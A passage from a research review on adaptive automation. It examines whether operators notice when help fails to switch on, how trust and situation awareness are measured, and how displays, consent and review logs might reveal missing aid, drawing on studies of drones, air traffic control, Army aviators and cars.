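Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the first experiment with 80 people and one change. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the recommendation, and could then switch. This time trust stayed flat in both groups. When people disagreed with the software, they tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was.

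Holland and colleagues take this as a sign that people's dependence on automation can change without their trust changing. They suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge their own performance. A simpler explanation is also possible. Reliable software disagrees with people mostly when they are wrong, and people who are wrong about a picture they saw briefly are probably less sure of their answer. They would then switch more often without noticing how reliable the software was.

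### Does adaptive help deserve the trust it gets?

The best-known evidence that adaptive automation raises trust comes from two experiments in *Adaptive aiding of human-robot teaming* (de Visser and Parasuraman, 2011). In both, people supervised uncrewed air and ground vehicles in a detailed simulation.

In the first, participants flew a reconnaissance mission with target recognition software of low, medium or high reliability. Person and software together did better than either alone, which is a good reason to trust an aid even if it makes mistakes.

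In the second experiment, participants flew a similar mission under three conditions: no target recognition software, software that worked the same way throughout, and adaptive software that responded to task load. Trust and self-confidence were higher, and workload was lower, with the adaptive software than in the other two conditions.

This result supports adaptive automation, but it can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. Researchers would need to know how often help failed to come when a participant needed it, and how often the participant noticed. A trigger based on task load should rarely miss a busy period in a simulation, because the experimenters decide when they occur. But it would miss a participant who was struggling during an easy period, and a trust rating would not reveal that failure.

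Yang and colleagues' results suggest another reason for the higher ratings. Their participants gave the aid more credit for correct advice when their own first choice had been wrong (1.9 points versus 1.2). Adaptive help comes when the work is hard, so people may give it more credit for each success than they give help that is always on. Trust could then be higher even if the software were no more reliable.

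The rise in self-confidence is equally hard to interpret. People may have felt more confident because the software helped them at the right moments, but operators who cope with hard periods alone, without realising that help was due, might also gain confidence. Higher self-confidence and lower reported workload could accompany either deserved or false trust.

Other comparisons are less favourable to adaptive help. Johnson, summarising several, reports that people under high stress had more self-confidence when they switched the help themselves than when the machine did. Help that responded to performance sometimes increased workload and fatigue. The benefit in de Visser and Parasuraman's experiment may therefore depend partly on using task load to trigger the help.

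### What people say and what they do

If ratings are unreliable, a designer might watch what operators do instead. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) compared trust ratings with behavior in 17 US Army aviators who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators simultaneously tracked a target, monitored gauges, answered radio calls and managed resources such as fuel.

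Automation was available for every task. The aviators could switch it on themselves (delegation, in Ranes and colleagues' terms) or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped below a threshold (compliance). The system was therefore partly adaptive, though the aviators could decline the prompts. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two. After each trial the aviators completed Jian and colleagues' questionnaire.

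Aviators who were generally inclined to trust automation also gave this system higher trust ratings. But neither that inclination nor the ratings predicted how long aviators used the automation, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they accepted its prompts. They used it about as much at 70 percent reliability as at 90 percent.

The work itself was a much better predictor of whether aviators used the automation. They turned it on themselves in 59 of 68 opportunities for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking, but only 25 of 68 for radio calls and 24 of 68 for gauges. They accepted prompts more often when they reported higher workload. Scores were about one point higher for every additional 10 percent of the time that aviators used the automation, but they did not report less workload.

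Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires alone are not enough to predict how aviators will use automation. They suggest that the aviators considered both levels of reliability good enough. The aviators may also have failed to notice the difference, because it came partly from changes in how quickly the automation responded, and slow responses can be hard to see. The researchers compared use of the automation at the two levels, but not trust ratings, so their results don't show whether the aviators noticed.

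With only 17 people, the study could easily have failed to detect a modest link between trust and use. Ranes and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to adaptive automation or to very unreliable systems.

Even so, if stated trust has little influence on what people do, false trust may do less harm than its size suggests. But a designer can't assume that operators are safe because their trust ratings are modest, since busy people may rely on a system they don't particularly trust.

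Measures of behaviour have a further weakness in adaptive systems. Time spent with the automation engaged reflects the aviators' choices because they controlled the switch, but when a trigger controls it, the measure reflects when the trigger turns the automation on and off. Researchers would have to look for signs that operators are counting on help that has not yet come, such as accepting extra work or putting off a difficult task.

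### Blaming oneself and blaming a sound system

When the software fails to provide aid and the outcome is bad, trust ought to fall, but it may not if operators think the mistake was their own. In the drone mission, an overloaded operator who mislabels a lorry does so by hand, with the software off. Unless the operator knows that the software should have been on, they have little reason to blame it.

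No published experiment seems to have measured how often operators blame themselves for missing an aid's failure. The nearest evidence is Yang and colleagues' finding that trust fell slightly less when the person's own first choice was also wrong, as if people took some of the blame themselves. The difference was marginal, so this is weak support.

People tend to credit themselves for good outcomes and blame circumstances for bad ones, which psychologists call the self-serving bias. Yang and colleagues suggest that this bias may explain why a correct final choice did not significantly raise people's trust in an aid that had corrected them. If the bias is strong, operators should instead be quick to blame the system when things go wrong. But an operator who doesn't know that help was due can protect their self-esteem by blaming the radio traffic.

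Self-blame could make the problem worse. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people used automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. Operators who lose confidence in themselves after a missed aid may therefore rely more on the system. Rittenberg and colleagues found that the software's reliability affected trust more when people's self-confidence was higher. If this also holds for triggers, operators who blame themselves may become worse at judging the system. However, the experiment did not manipulate self-confidence, so it cannot show whether self-confidence caused the difference.

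Operators can also distrust a system that is working properly. Suppose the drone software is meant only to keep the operator above 50 percent on the map task. On Monday the radio is busy and the operator feels exhausted, but catches 60 percent of the changes, so the software stays off. On Tuesday the radio is quiet, but the operator's mind wanders and the score drops to 45 percent, so the software comes on. Both decisions were correct, but to the operator it seems that the software helped only on the easier day.

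This operator would probably give the system low marks for predictability and for responding similarly to similar circumstances, because the operator's criteria for similarity differ from those the software uses. Ranes and colleagues note that people who distrust automation tend not to use it, and that they add to their own workload by monitoring it more than necessary.

Undeserved distrust can also hide undeserved trust when the two errors cancel out. In the earlier example, help was due in 100 cases, the system provided it in 80, and the operator noticed five of the 20 misses. If the operator also mistakes for failures 15 busy periods in which the system rightly stayed off, they will count 80 successes and 20 failures, five real and 15 imagined. An engineer who compared the resulting estimate of 80 percent with the true figure would find perfect calibration, although the operator had overlooked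 15 real failures.

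## Awareness of the task and awareness of the automation

Trust ratings record opinions, but situation awareness seems easier to check. An experimenter can ask where the nearest aircraft is, or whether a fault has cleared, and compare the answer with the simulator's records. Operators need to be aware of the automation as well as the task, though. Someone who compensates for a failed aid without noticing the failure can understand the task correctly while still believing that the aid works.

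### Right about the traffic, wrong about the software

Awareness of the task covers things like traffic, targets and faults, while awareness of the automation covers what the machine is doing, what it has left to the operator and what it will do next.

Suppose an air traffic controller in a simulation uses conflict-warning software that should come on whenever she is overloaded. One morning the traffic builds up, but a loose sensor makes her look calm, so the software stays off. She assumes it is on because it usually comes on at this hour. She notices two aircraft converging and turns one away, long before she would have expected a warning. An experimenter then pauses the simulation and asks her six questions.

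| Question | Her answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which aircraft did you just turn? | The southern arrival | The southern arrival |
| How many aircraft are waiting to land? | Four | Four |
| Which pair will need attention next? | The two northern arrivals | The two northern arrivals |
| Is the conflict warning on? | Yes | No |
| Who is checking for conflicts? | The software and I | Only the controller |
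| What happens if the northern arrivals get too close while you are on the telephone? | A warning sounds | No warning sounds |

The controller answers every question about the traffic correctly and every question about the software incorrectly. If the experimenter had asked only about aircraft, her awareness would have looked perfect. Her combined score on all six questions is 50 percent, which could be mistaken for a sign that she is losing track of the traffic.

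Pilots make similar mode errors. O'Hara and Higgins describe a classification by Silva and Hansman (2015), based on flight management systems. The automation may change mode without the crew realising. Like the controller, the crew may believe a change happened when it did not. Or the automation may change to one mode while the crew believes it has changed to another.

This classification leaves out another mistake the controller could make. She could know that the software was off but wrongly assume that it was off because her workload was normal. Asking her whether the software was on would not reveal this mistake.

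O'Hara and Higgins reviewed the effects of adaptive automation on awareness and found that awareness improved in some studies but not in others. Many of the studies did not make clear which kind of awareness was measured, so two studies could reach opposite results without contradicting each other. O'Hara and Higgins suggest that awareness may improve when the operator and the automation share tasks, and may fall for tasks that the automation does separately.

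In their robot arm experiment, Li and colleagues measured whether people knew the current configuration of the automation. O'Hara and Higgins do not give the scores, but they report that some participants were occasionally confused when a performance trigger unexpectedly changed the help.

### Questions during a pause and ratings afterwards

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) uses questions like those in the example. Experimenters freeze a simulation at random moments, blank the displays and ask participants what was happening. The questions usually cover all three parts of Endsley's definition of awareness. The experimenters then score the answers against the simulator's data.

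Because the displays are blank, SAGAT also tests memory. An operator who looks up whether an aid is on instead of trying to remember it may score badly despite working sensibly. An FAA study of air traffic control instructors used SAGAT alongside a questioning technique that did not depend on memory.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is easier to use because participants rate themselves after the task. In its short form, they rate their understanding of the situation, the demands it made on their attention and the attention they had available. The score is:

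SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose the controller rates her understanding at 6 out of 7, the demand at 6 and her supply of attention at 5. Her score is 6 − (6 − 5) = 5. If the software had come on and reduced the demand to 4, her score would have been 7. Without the software's help, she scores two points lower, but only because she was busier. A surge in traffic would have the same effect, so an experimenter would have no reason to suspect the software.

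Her rating for understanding is no more helpful. A second controller with the same traffic, beliefs and workload, but whose software really was on, would give the same rating because the two would have identical experiences. A self-rating can reflect only what the person is aware of, so a missing fact does not lower it unless the person suspects that something is missing. *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*, a guide to the method, quotes Endsley's view that a self-rating probably measures how confident people are in their awareness.

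SAGAT can reveal the difference between the two controllers only if it includes a question about the software. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, counted 38 tools for measuring awareness and found limited evidence of validity for most of them. SAGAT had the most extensive evidence, although there were concerns about its practicality. That evidence does not establish which questions an experimenter should ask.

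The choice also matters outside the laboratory, because developers often have to show that a new system maintains or improves situational awareness. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) point out in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that there is no single standard way to measure it in operational testing. A developer could presumably meet the requirement without asking operators anything about the automation.

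### The drone experiment in detail

The 2009 drone experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues is often cited as evidence that adaptive automation helps awareness. Sixteen adults aged 18 to 28 each flew 12 five-minute missions, four by hand, four with fixed help and four with adaptive help. The radio task was harder in half the missions.

An icon on the map moved eight times during each mission. The target recognition software came on halfway through, after the fourth move, either for everyone (fixed help) or only for participants below the 50 percent threshold (adaptive help). Participants also answered yes-or-no questions over the radio, such as whether there were enemy troops in a particular sector. Unlike in SAGAT, the simulation kept running while they answered.

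The first two rows of the table cover the second half of each mission, and the third covers the whole mission.

| | By hand | Fixed help | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes caught | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

All the differences were significant except the one between fixed and adaptive help on the awareness questions. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that their test may have been too insensitive, because each participant answered only two questions in the second half of a mission. They report that adaptive help improved the detection of map changes over fixed help by 54 percent in one passage and by 34 percent in another. Their averages imply about 35 percent.

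Adaptation seems unlikely to have produced this advantage. In 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, participants got the same software at the same moment as in the fixed condition. In the other four, all with the easier radio task, the software stayed off. Parasuraman and colleagues credit the system's sensitivity to differences between people, but this could have affected only those four missions, and the results were the same when they left out the participants who did not get the software. The advantage may be due to chance or to some other difference between the conditions.

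Four changes are also very few to base a trigger on. Someone who catches 30 percent of changes in the long run has about a 35 percent chance of catching at least two of four, and would then get no help.

The missions flown by hand may be more informative about missed aids. Participants knew that the software might come on, and a message announced it when it did. When they caught fewer than two of the first four changes in a mission flown by hand, the software stayed off, although the adaptive rule would have turned it on. If participants did not know which condition they were in, those missions were effectively missed aids.

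Participants had the lowest task awareness scores, 29.7 percent, when they flew missions by hand. This weakens the idea that doing the work by hand keeps people aware of the task. But guessing would have given them 50 percent, so they probably left many questions unanswered. If so, the score partly reflects a lack of time to answer.

The experiment does not show whether those participants made up for the missing software. The researchers analysed target identification only in the first half of each mission, because software did that work in the second half of the other two conditions. They also reported nothing about awareness of the automation. The paper gives four examples of the awareness questions, and none asks whether the target recognition software was on or what would turn it on.

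### Help on someone else's schedule

Sebok and colleagues made their tracking experiment a fairer test of adaptation by giving a second group help on the same schedule as the first. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues did the same in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*.

Forty students kept a moving circle centred with a joystick, managed fuel and watched four gauges. Software corrected most of the abnormal gauge readings but missed either 10 or 35 percent of them, depending on the group, and students had to catch those. For half the students, the electrical activity of their own brain switched the tracking task between manual and automatic control. The system calculated an engagement index from the strength of three kinds of brain wave:

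engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

To keep engagement steady, the system updated the index every two seconds and compared it with the student's average during a 20-minute practice session.

Each of the other students received the schedule of switches that a student in the first group had produced. This is called a yoked control. It also imitates a bad trigger, because help turned on and off regardless of the student's own state.

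To measure awareness, the researchers surrounded the tasks with extra displays, such as oil pressure and heading. After each of three 15-minute trials, they blanked the screen and asked the students for the current values on five of these displays. They analysed data from 36 students after excluding four who could not do the tasks adequately.

The adaptive group recalled 68.1 percent of the values and the yoked group 60.7 percent, but the difference was not significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in tracking, fuel management, gauge monitoring or reported workload. Help on the wrong schedule therefore had no clear effect on performance, although a study this small could easily have missed one.

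The timing seemed to matter only for some students. Before the experiment, the researchers used a questionnaire about attitudes to everyday automation to divide the students into those more and less prone to complacency. The complacency-prone students recalled fewer values overall, but the gap depended on the schedule (p = .015). They did about as well as the others when the switches were based on their own brain activity, but worse when the switches followed someone else's schedule.

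Bailey and colleagues conclude that the adaptive system improved awareness in complacency-prone people. But the follow-up comparisons they list omit the most direct test, which would compare complacency-prone students in the two groups. Each group had only about nine such students.

The result also concerns awareness of the task, or at least of the surrounding displays. One display showed whether an autopilot was on, but its readings followed a script and were apparently unconnected to the software that took over the tracking. A student could therefore answer a question about this display correctly without knowing what the real automation was doing.

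In a second experiment, students switched on the tracking automation themselves by pressing a key, which gave them ten seconds of help. This should help operators keep track of the automation, because it changes only when they press the key or the ten seconds run out, but the researchers did not test this. The extra responsibility raised the students' workload and worsened their fuel management compared with yoked students, who received the same help without asking. Students with the key rated their workload at 73.5, and the yoked students rated theirs at 60.5. Awareness of the displays did not differ significantly between the groups. Most of the students with the key used the automation only about 7 percent of the time.

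### Which part of the job to automate

Awareness also depends on which part of the job the automation does. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control* (Perry, Segall and Kaber, 2005), eight people guided simulated aircraft to two airports while also watching a gauge. The gauge task switched the automation on and off, as in the air traffic simulation by Kaber and colleagues.

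Each person completed two trials by hand and two with each of four kinds of automation. The first gathered information by briefly showing each aircraft's route, speed and destination as a line swept around the radar. The second analysed information by listing the aircraft in a table and marking conflicts. The third recommended how to resolve conflicts, and the fourth handed aircraft near the airports to a simulated control tower.

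Earlier studies with SAGAT had found few differences in situation awareness between automated and manual air traffic control. This may be because controllers concentrate on the aircraft that currently matter, so questions about other aircraft mostly test memory for unimportant details. Perry and colleagues therefore paused each trial three times and asked nine questions about each of the three most important aircraft, giving participants a sketch of where those aircraft were.

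People perceived the situation significantly better when the automation gathered information than when they used any other kind of automation or worked by hand. Their overall awareness was also higher with information gathering than with the automation that handed aircraft to the tower. An earlier experiment by Kaber and Endsley, with a different task, found that awareness was better when the computer helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or carrying out actions. The best kind of automation for awareness may therefore depend on the task.

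Within the adaptive trials, people understood the traffic slightly better while working by hand than while the automation was on, although the difference was not quite significant (p = .06). Judging by the statistics, Perry and colleagues appear to have treated about 240 pauses as separate observations, even though they came from only eight people. This probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

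In the manual periods that followed automation, participants landed fewer aircraft in the trials with decision support or tower control than in those where the automation had gathered or analysed information. Perry and colleagues suggest that participants needed time to switch from the way of thinking that suited the decision aid to the one that suited manual control.

Part of this disadvantage may arise because the decision aid stayed on longer than the other kinds of automation, leaving less time to land aircraft by hand. The counts do not appear to be adjusted for that. The participants may also have changed how they worked. They had more conflicts with the decision aid on than with the information table on, and the researchers suspect they had learned to wait for a warning before acting.

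*Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing*, which seems to be a fuller report on the same project, discusses using awareness as a trigger for automation. A system that tested only awareness of aircraft would not help the controller in the example, because she answered every question about the traffic correctly.

### From a missed aid to the next handover

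These findings suggest how an unnoticed failure of the automation to turn on could cause harm later, even if it causes no immediate trouble. The operator keeps track of the task by continuing to do the work, but nothing corrects the operator's belief that the automation is on. The operator may then leave something to software that is not running.

Studies conflict on whether working by hand preserves awareness of the task. Perry and colleagues' near-significant result supports the idea that it does, as does an experiment by Dorneich and colleagues that O'Hara and Higgins describe. Participants in a simulated army platoon received up to about eight messages a minute. When their brain and heart signals showed high workload, software sent only the important messages by radio and the rest as text. This improved performance on the priority tasks but made participants less aware of the less important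 information. If the software had failed to turn on, they would probably have been more aware of that information but done worse on the priority tasks.

In the drone experiment, by contrast, people working by hand were the least aware of the task. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) also reports that awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload rose in an inspection task with unmanned vehicles. Working by hand probably helps awareness when operators have attention to spare and harms it when they don't. If so, the operators who are most aware of the task are the ones who needed the missing aid least.

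None of these experiments withheld help that was due and then asked people what they thought the software was doing, so it is an inference that operators come to misunderstand the automation. Research on mode errors shows that pilots can be mistaken about which mode is active, but not how often a failure to provide aid leads to such a mistake. Some operators will check what the software is doing, and others will never have formed a belief about it.

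The burden of a handover has been partly measured, but only for automation that worked and then switched off. Perry and colleagues found that people had a lower workload after decision support switched off than in trials done entirely by hand, perhaps because the aid's advice had already resolved some conflicts. An operator taking over after the aid had failed would not have that advantage.

No one has measured the handover that worries designers most, in which the operator hands over a task and the automation does not take it on. In the example, the controller's mistaken belief that the software is on does no harm while she is watching the traffic. Twenty minutes later the telephone rings and she turns away from the radar, counting on the software to warn her about the two northern arrivals, but it is still off and nobody is watching them.

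## Whether displays, consent and practice make missing help visible

The controller who turned away to take a telephone call did not know that the conflict warning was off. A small light on her screen could have shown her this, but not that the warning should have been on.

Designers have three main remedies. They can display what an adaptive system is measuring and why it acts. They can make the system ask before it changes the help, or let the operator make the change. They can also schedule regular manual work or train people on automation that fails. Most of the evidence concerns help that arrives or automation already running, so it applies only indirectly to help that never starts.

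### A panel that shows the trigger

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested displays and consent together on 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, the aviators did four tasks at once: pressing buttons to put out warning lights, tuning radios when they heard their own call sign, keeping a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and managing the fuel in two tanks.

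Software could take over any of the four jobs, with a target score of about 80 percent on each. The researchers had modelled the workload of all 192 combinations of task states, and the software's trigger used these values rather than bodily signals. The software looked up the workload for the current moment and for five seconds ahead. If workload rose above an upper threshold, the software chose the job whose automation should relieve the aviator most. If workload fell below a lower threshold, it chose a job to give back.

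Each aviator completed four ten-minute blocks, one for each combination of two displays and two levels of control. The transparent display had a side panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, and let the aviator adjust to some extent how the software made its decisions. The opaque display showed only the switches for the four jobs. With each display, the software reassigned jobs by itself in one block, and the aviator could not intervene. In the other block, it only coloured a switch, red to suggest handing a job over and green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided.

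The researchers collected workload ratings, heart and pupil recordings, and task scores. They measured awareness by freezing the simulation and asking questions, as in SAGAT. They measured trust with a questionnaire and an eye tracker, treating less time looking at an automated job as a sign of more trust.

| Average | No panel, software switches | No panel, aviator decides | Panel, software switches | Panel, aviator decides |
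|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio score (higher is better) | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Awareness: perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Awareness: comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Awareness: projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
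| Trust in the automation's performance (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Time looking at the fuel job while automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

Vogl and colleagues analysed workload, awareness and trust separately, combining about ten measures for each. They conclude that the panel raised workload (p = .002) but did not by itself raise trust (p = .098). They also conclude that aviators did best overall when they had no panel and had the final say over switching. They recommend this arrangement as the default for Army cockpits, with explanations available on request.

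The averages do not fit all of these conclusions. The panel by itself made a significant difference to only two workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score. Both were better with the panel in the published table, but Vogl and colleagues describe them as worse. The researchers reversed the sign of the performance scores before combining them, which may have caused the error. But that would not explain the mismatch for projection, which they describe as better without the panel and whose sign was not reversed. Swapping the table's column labels would correct projection and multitasking, but would then contradict what they report about comprehension. The workload ratings hardly differed. A transparent display could plausibly raise workload, since a busy pilot has one more thing to read, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

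The experiment also can't show whether the panel would make missing help easier to notice. The researchers did not deliberately withhold help, and they don't report how often help was due but did not come. The trigger responded to the state of the tasks, not the aviator. An aviator who struggled during a period the model rated as easy would have had no help, and the results would not have shown this as a failure.

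### What the meta-analysis compared

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 studies, appears to contradict the Army study. Adaptive automation raised trust by about 0.40 standard deviations, which would put the average person with adaptive help above about 66 percent of people without it in trust. Johnson concludes that trust is healthier when the system shows users what it is changing and why, and lets them quickly override it.

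The figure of 0.40, though, compares adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work, not visible triggers with hidden ones, and Johnson counts a system as adaptive even if the operator does the switching. Johnson graded the transparency of each system as low, moderate or high but gives no separate results for the three grades. One study cited in favour of transparency, by de Visser and Parasuraman, compared adaptive software with fixed software and with none. Johnson also mentions a study in which a simple transparency display improved people's use of an adaptive decision aid, but does not identify the study.

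Vogl and colleagues compared two displays of the same adaptive system, so their study is the better test of what a display does, although its results are hard to interpret. Johnson's finding suggests that people tend to trust adaptive systems more than the alternatives. The remarks on transparency are Johnson's interpretation of patterns across studies that differed in many other ways.

Higher trust is also the wrong goal for a display of missing help. If operators have false trust because they overlooked 15 of 20 missed aids, a display that revealed all 20 should lower their trust ratings. Johnson also warns that people may over-trust a system that adapts in the background because they assume it will catch everything.

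### Displays for a car that misses a hazard

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested displays during silent failures, in which a self-driving system misses a hazard and gives no warning. The level of automation was fixed, with the car driving itself while the driver supervised. The 48 drivers used a simulator that showed markings over the road ahead, as a head-up display would.

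One group of 12 drivers saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected. Another saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half by night. Each driver met six hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The failure was visible in the markings because the hazard had no box, the green line ran straight through it, or both.

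After each event, drivers rated their awareness and their trust in the system. The overall average for awareness was 5.2 out of 7. Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display and 0.45 points higher than drivers who saw both kinds of marking. The second difference suggests that the two kinds together were too much to take in.

Drivers who saw the path display, however, rated their trust 15.5 points higher than those with no display, and drivers who saw both markings rated it 20.8 points higher, against an overall average of 45.7. They gave all these ratings after events in which the car had failed. Some trust was reasonable because the car had driven properly between events, but the display raised trust without making the car more reliable.

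Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events analysed. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did. Wang and colleagues found an indirect link. Drivers with any of the displays reported more awareness, and drivers who reported more awareness were more likely to take over. They interpret this as evidence that the displays work by raising awareness. But drivers rated their awareness after the event, when they knew whether they had taken over, so taking over may have raised the ratings rather than the reverse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

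The driver can notice when the boxes fail by seeing a pedestrian on the road who has no box. An operator whose workload aid fails to come on has no equivalent cue, only the feeling of being busy and a switch that is off, as it is for much of the day.

### Displaying something that did not happen

Most displays for adaptive automation report changes. Johnson recommends that a system show its current mode and preferably the reason for it, such as high workload. This explains help that has come, but when needed help doesn't come, the mode stays the same and there is no change for the display to explain.

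A designer could always show the trigger's reading, notify the operator whenever the software checks whether help is due and leaves the aid off, or review the record with the operator afterwards. The table compares what each method could reveal about three faults, assuming the operator pays attention.

| Fault | Constant readout | Notice of withheld help | Review after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
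| Sensor reads too low | Reading looks wrong to an operator who feels overloaded | Notice gives a false reassurance, or does not appear | Fault appears if reviewers have other evidence of overload |
| Threshold set too high | Reading stays just short of the threshold | Notice appears | Fault appears if reviewers know when help was due |
| Wait too long | Reading passes the threshold but the aid is still off | Notice can show that help is pending | Times in the log show the delay |

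A constant readout would have helped the drone operator. A line showing "55%, help starts below 50%" would have explained why the target recognition software was off. An operator who was leaving messages unanswered could then have worked out that this was a fault, though the readout alone would not have shown it.

A readout takes attention, and the operator who most needs the readout has the least attention to spare. It also changes what a performance trigger measures. If the drone operator knows the threshold, they can get help fastest by ignoring two map changes. Another operator might treat the score as a grade and work harder to keep it up, which would prevent the help from being triggered. Johnson notes that people can already experience performance triggers as a form of correction.

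In the Army experiment, Vogl and colleagues tested a panel that gave a constant readout, but not with missed aids. The experiment did not include a notice of withheld help or a review.

A notice that the aid has stayed off would appear far too often unless the designer restricted it. The illustrative detector described earlier misses 2.4 of the 12 overloaded minutes in an hour and correctly leaves the aid off in 43.2 of the other 48. If a notice appeared for every minute the aid stayed off, the operator would see about 46 an hour, and only 5 percent would mark a minute when the aid was needed. If the designer limited notices to readings just below the threshold, and this kept half of the notices for minutes when the aid was needed and a tenth of the rest, the operator would see five or six an hour, and about one in five would mark a minute when the aid was needed. The other half of the misses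 would produce no notice.

People can also miss a notice that does appear. *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh, 2005) describes Inagaki's experience of driving a car with automatic lane keeping on expressways around Tokyo. He was acting as a tense driver and gripped the wheel. He heard a voice message but did not catch its meaning. Some time later he expected the car to steer itself round a gentle curve, but it went straight across the lane boundary. The computer had classified him as not actively driving, based on the forces on the steering wheel, and had handed the steering back to him. This was only one drive, but it involved a real adaptive system on a real road, and the driver was an expert on such systems. The message had announced a change, which should be easier to grasp than a message that nothing has changed.

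A review needs a good log, and *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that could supply part of one. The assistant takes over routine jobs, such as preparing a handover to the next sector, but never the separation of aircraft. It scores traffic, task load and the controller's mental state from 1 to 3, both for the present and for the predicted near future, and takes a weighted average of the two scores for each. The highest of the three averages determines how much help the controller gets, provided it stays past a threshold for a minimum time.

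The system can log each change in help along with the measure that crossed the threshold. The log would help explain unneeded aid, but it would not show when the system failed to give aid unless designers also recorded readings when nothing changed. These readings would also be useful because the design does not allow the system to move to its most active mode if the estimate of the controller's mental state is unreliable. This rule is cautious, but it means that a loose sensor can reduce the help a busy controller gets. The paper specifies the design but does not test its effect on performance.

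Evidence from other kinds of automation suggests that a review could correct false trust. Trust dropped after each failure when Yang and colleagues gave people feedback, but stayed flat when Holland and colleagues gave none. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. A review of bad outcomes alone would be of little use. In the earlier example, where operators made up for 18 of 20 missed aids, it would include only the other two. Even a full review would come too late to help the operator during that shift.

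### Asking the operator first

Requiring an operator's consent to a change ensures that the operator knows about it. Veyrié and colleagues describe an assistant with three levels of initiative. In its manual mode it only monitors and informs. In the next mode it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval. In the most active mode it takes the task at once, notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto.

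The Army experiment provides some evidence that consent helps people keep track of the automation. Its comprehension questions included one that most awareness tests leave out, about which jobs had been automated in the previous round. Aviators scored 0.85 and 0.82 on comprehension when they made the decisions, compared with 0.70 and 0.57 when the software did. They also did much better on the radio task, but they scored lower on perception (0.51 and 0.60, against 0.62 and 0.66), so deciding when to switch may have taken attention from the displays.

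The effect on trust is harder to interpret. Vogl and colleagues' trust questionnaire showed no significant difference, which fits the gap between what aviators say about automation and how they use it. The combined trust score did differ, but the only single measure that differed significantly was how long aviators looked at the fuel job while the software was doing it. They looked less when they had handed it over themselves. The researchers call this better-calibrated trust, but aviators had good reason to watch the software when it could return the job without asking, and looking less at software that scores about 80 percent is not clearly an improvement.

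Consent alone does not solve the problem of missing help, because an operator can refuse help only when the system offers it. O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive systems work better when they follow the etiquette of human crews, but even polite colleagues seldom say that they considered helping and decided against it.

The operator's own switch is more useful here because it works even if the trigger does not. If the drone operator turns on the software when the system had not suggested it, the log records the key press, and an engineer can check whether the trigger should have acted. Some of these key presses would reflect habit or curiosity, and the log would have no record of an operator who copes by hand.

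Operators may not use the switch enough for this to work. Most students who had their own key in Bailey and colleagues' experiment seldom used it, and the responsibility added to their workload. An overloaded operator has to notice the overload, decide what to hand over and then hand it over, which is the extra work that adaptive automation was meant to remove.

In Li and colleagues' robot arm experiment, unexpected changes in the automation confused some participants. This should not happen to operators who command the changes themselves, but combining the operator's command with a performance trigger generally worked better than using either alone. This suggests keeping the automatic trigger and adding a switch that lets the operator command changes.

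### Who decides when time is short

A system that waits for consent before acting may act too late. Inagaki and colleagues examined this with a computer simulation of a car following another at 100 km/h. The car ahead brakes hard, and the automatic cruise control cannot slow the following car enough with its ordinary braking. The researchers compared three designs that all alert the driver. The first does nothing more, the second brakes by itself if the driver does not respond within two seconds, and the third brakes hard immediately.

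The simulated driver grew more relaxed after a run of smooth events and more vigilant after an alarming one. A vigilant driver took about 1.5 seconds to respond to the alert, and a very relaxed one took about 3 seconds. Some drivers panicked or did not respond at all. The figures below are collisions in 5,000 simulated drives in which the driver relaxed by one step after every ten smooth events in a row and one event in ten was alarming.

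| Distance between the cars | Alert only | Alert, then braking after two seconds | Alert and immediate braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 metres | 1,300 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 metres | 1,478 | 1,280 | 0 |

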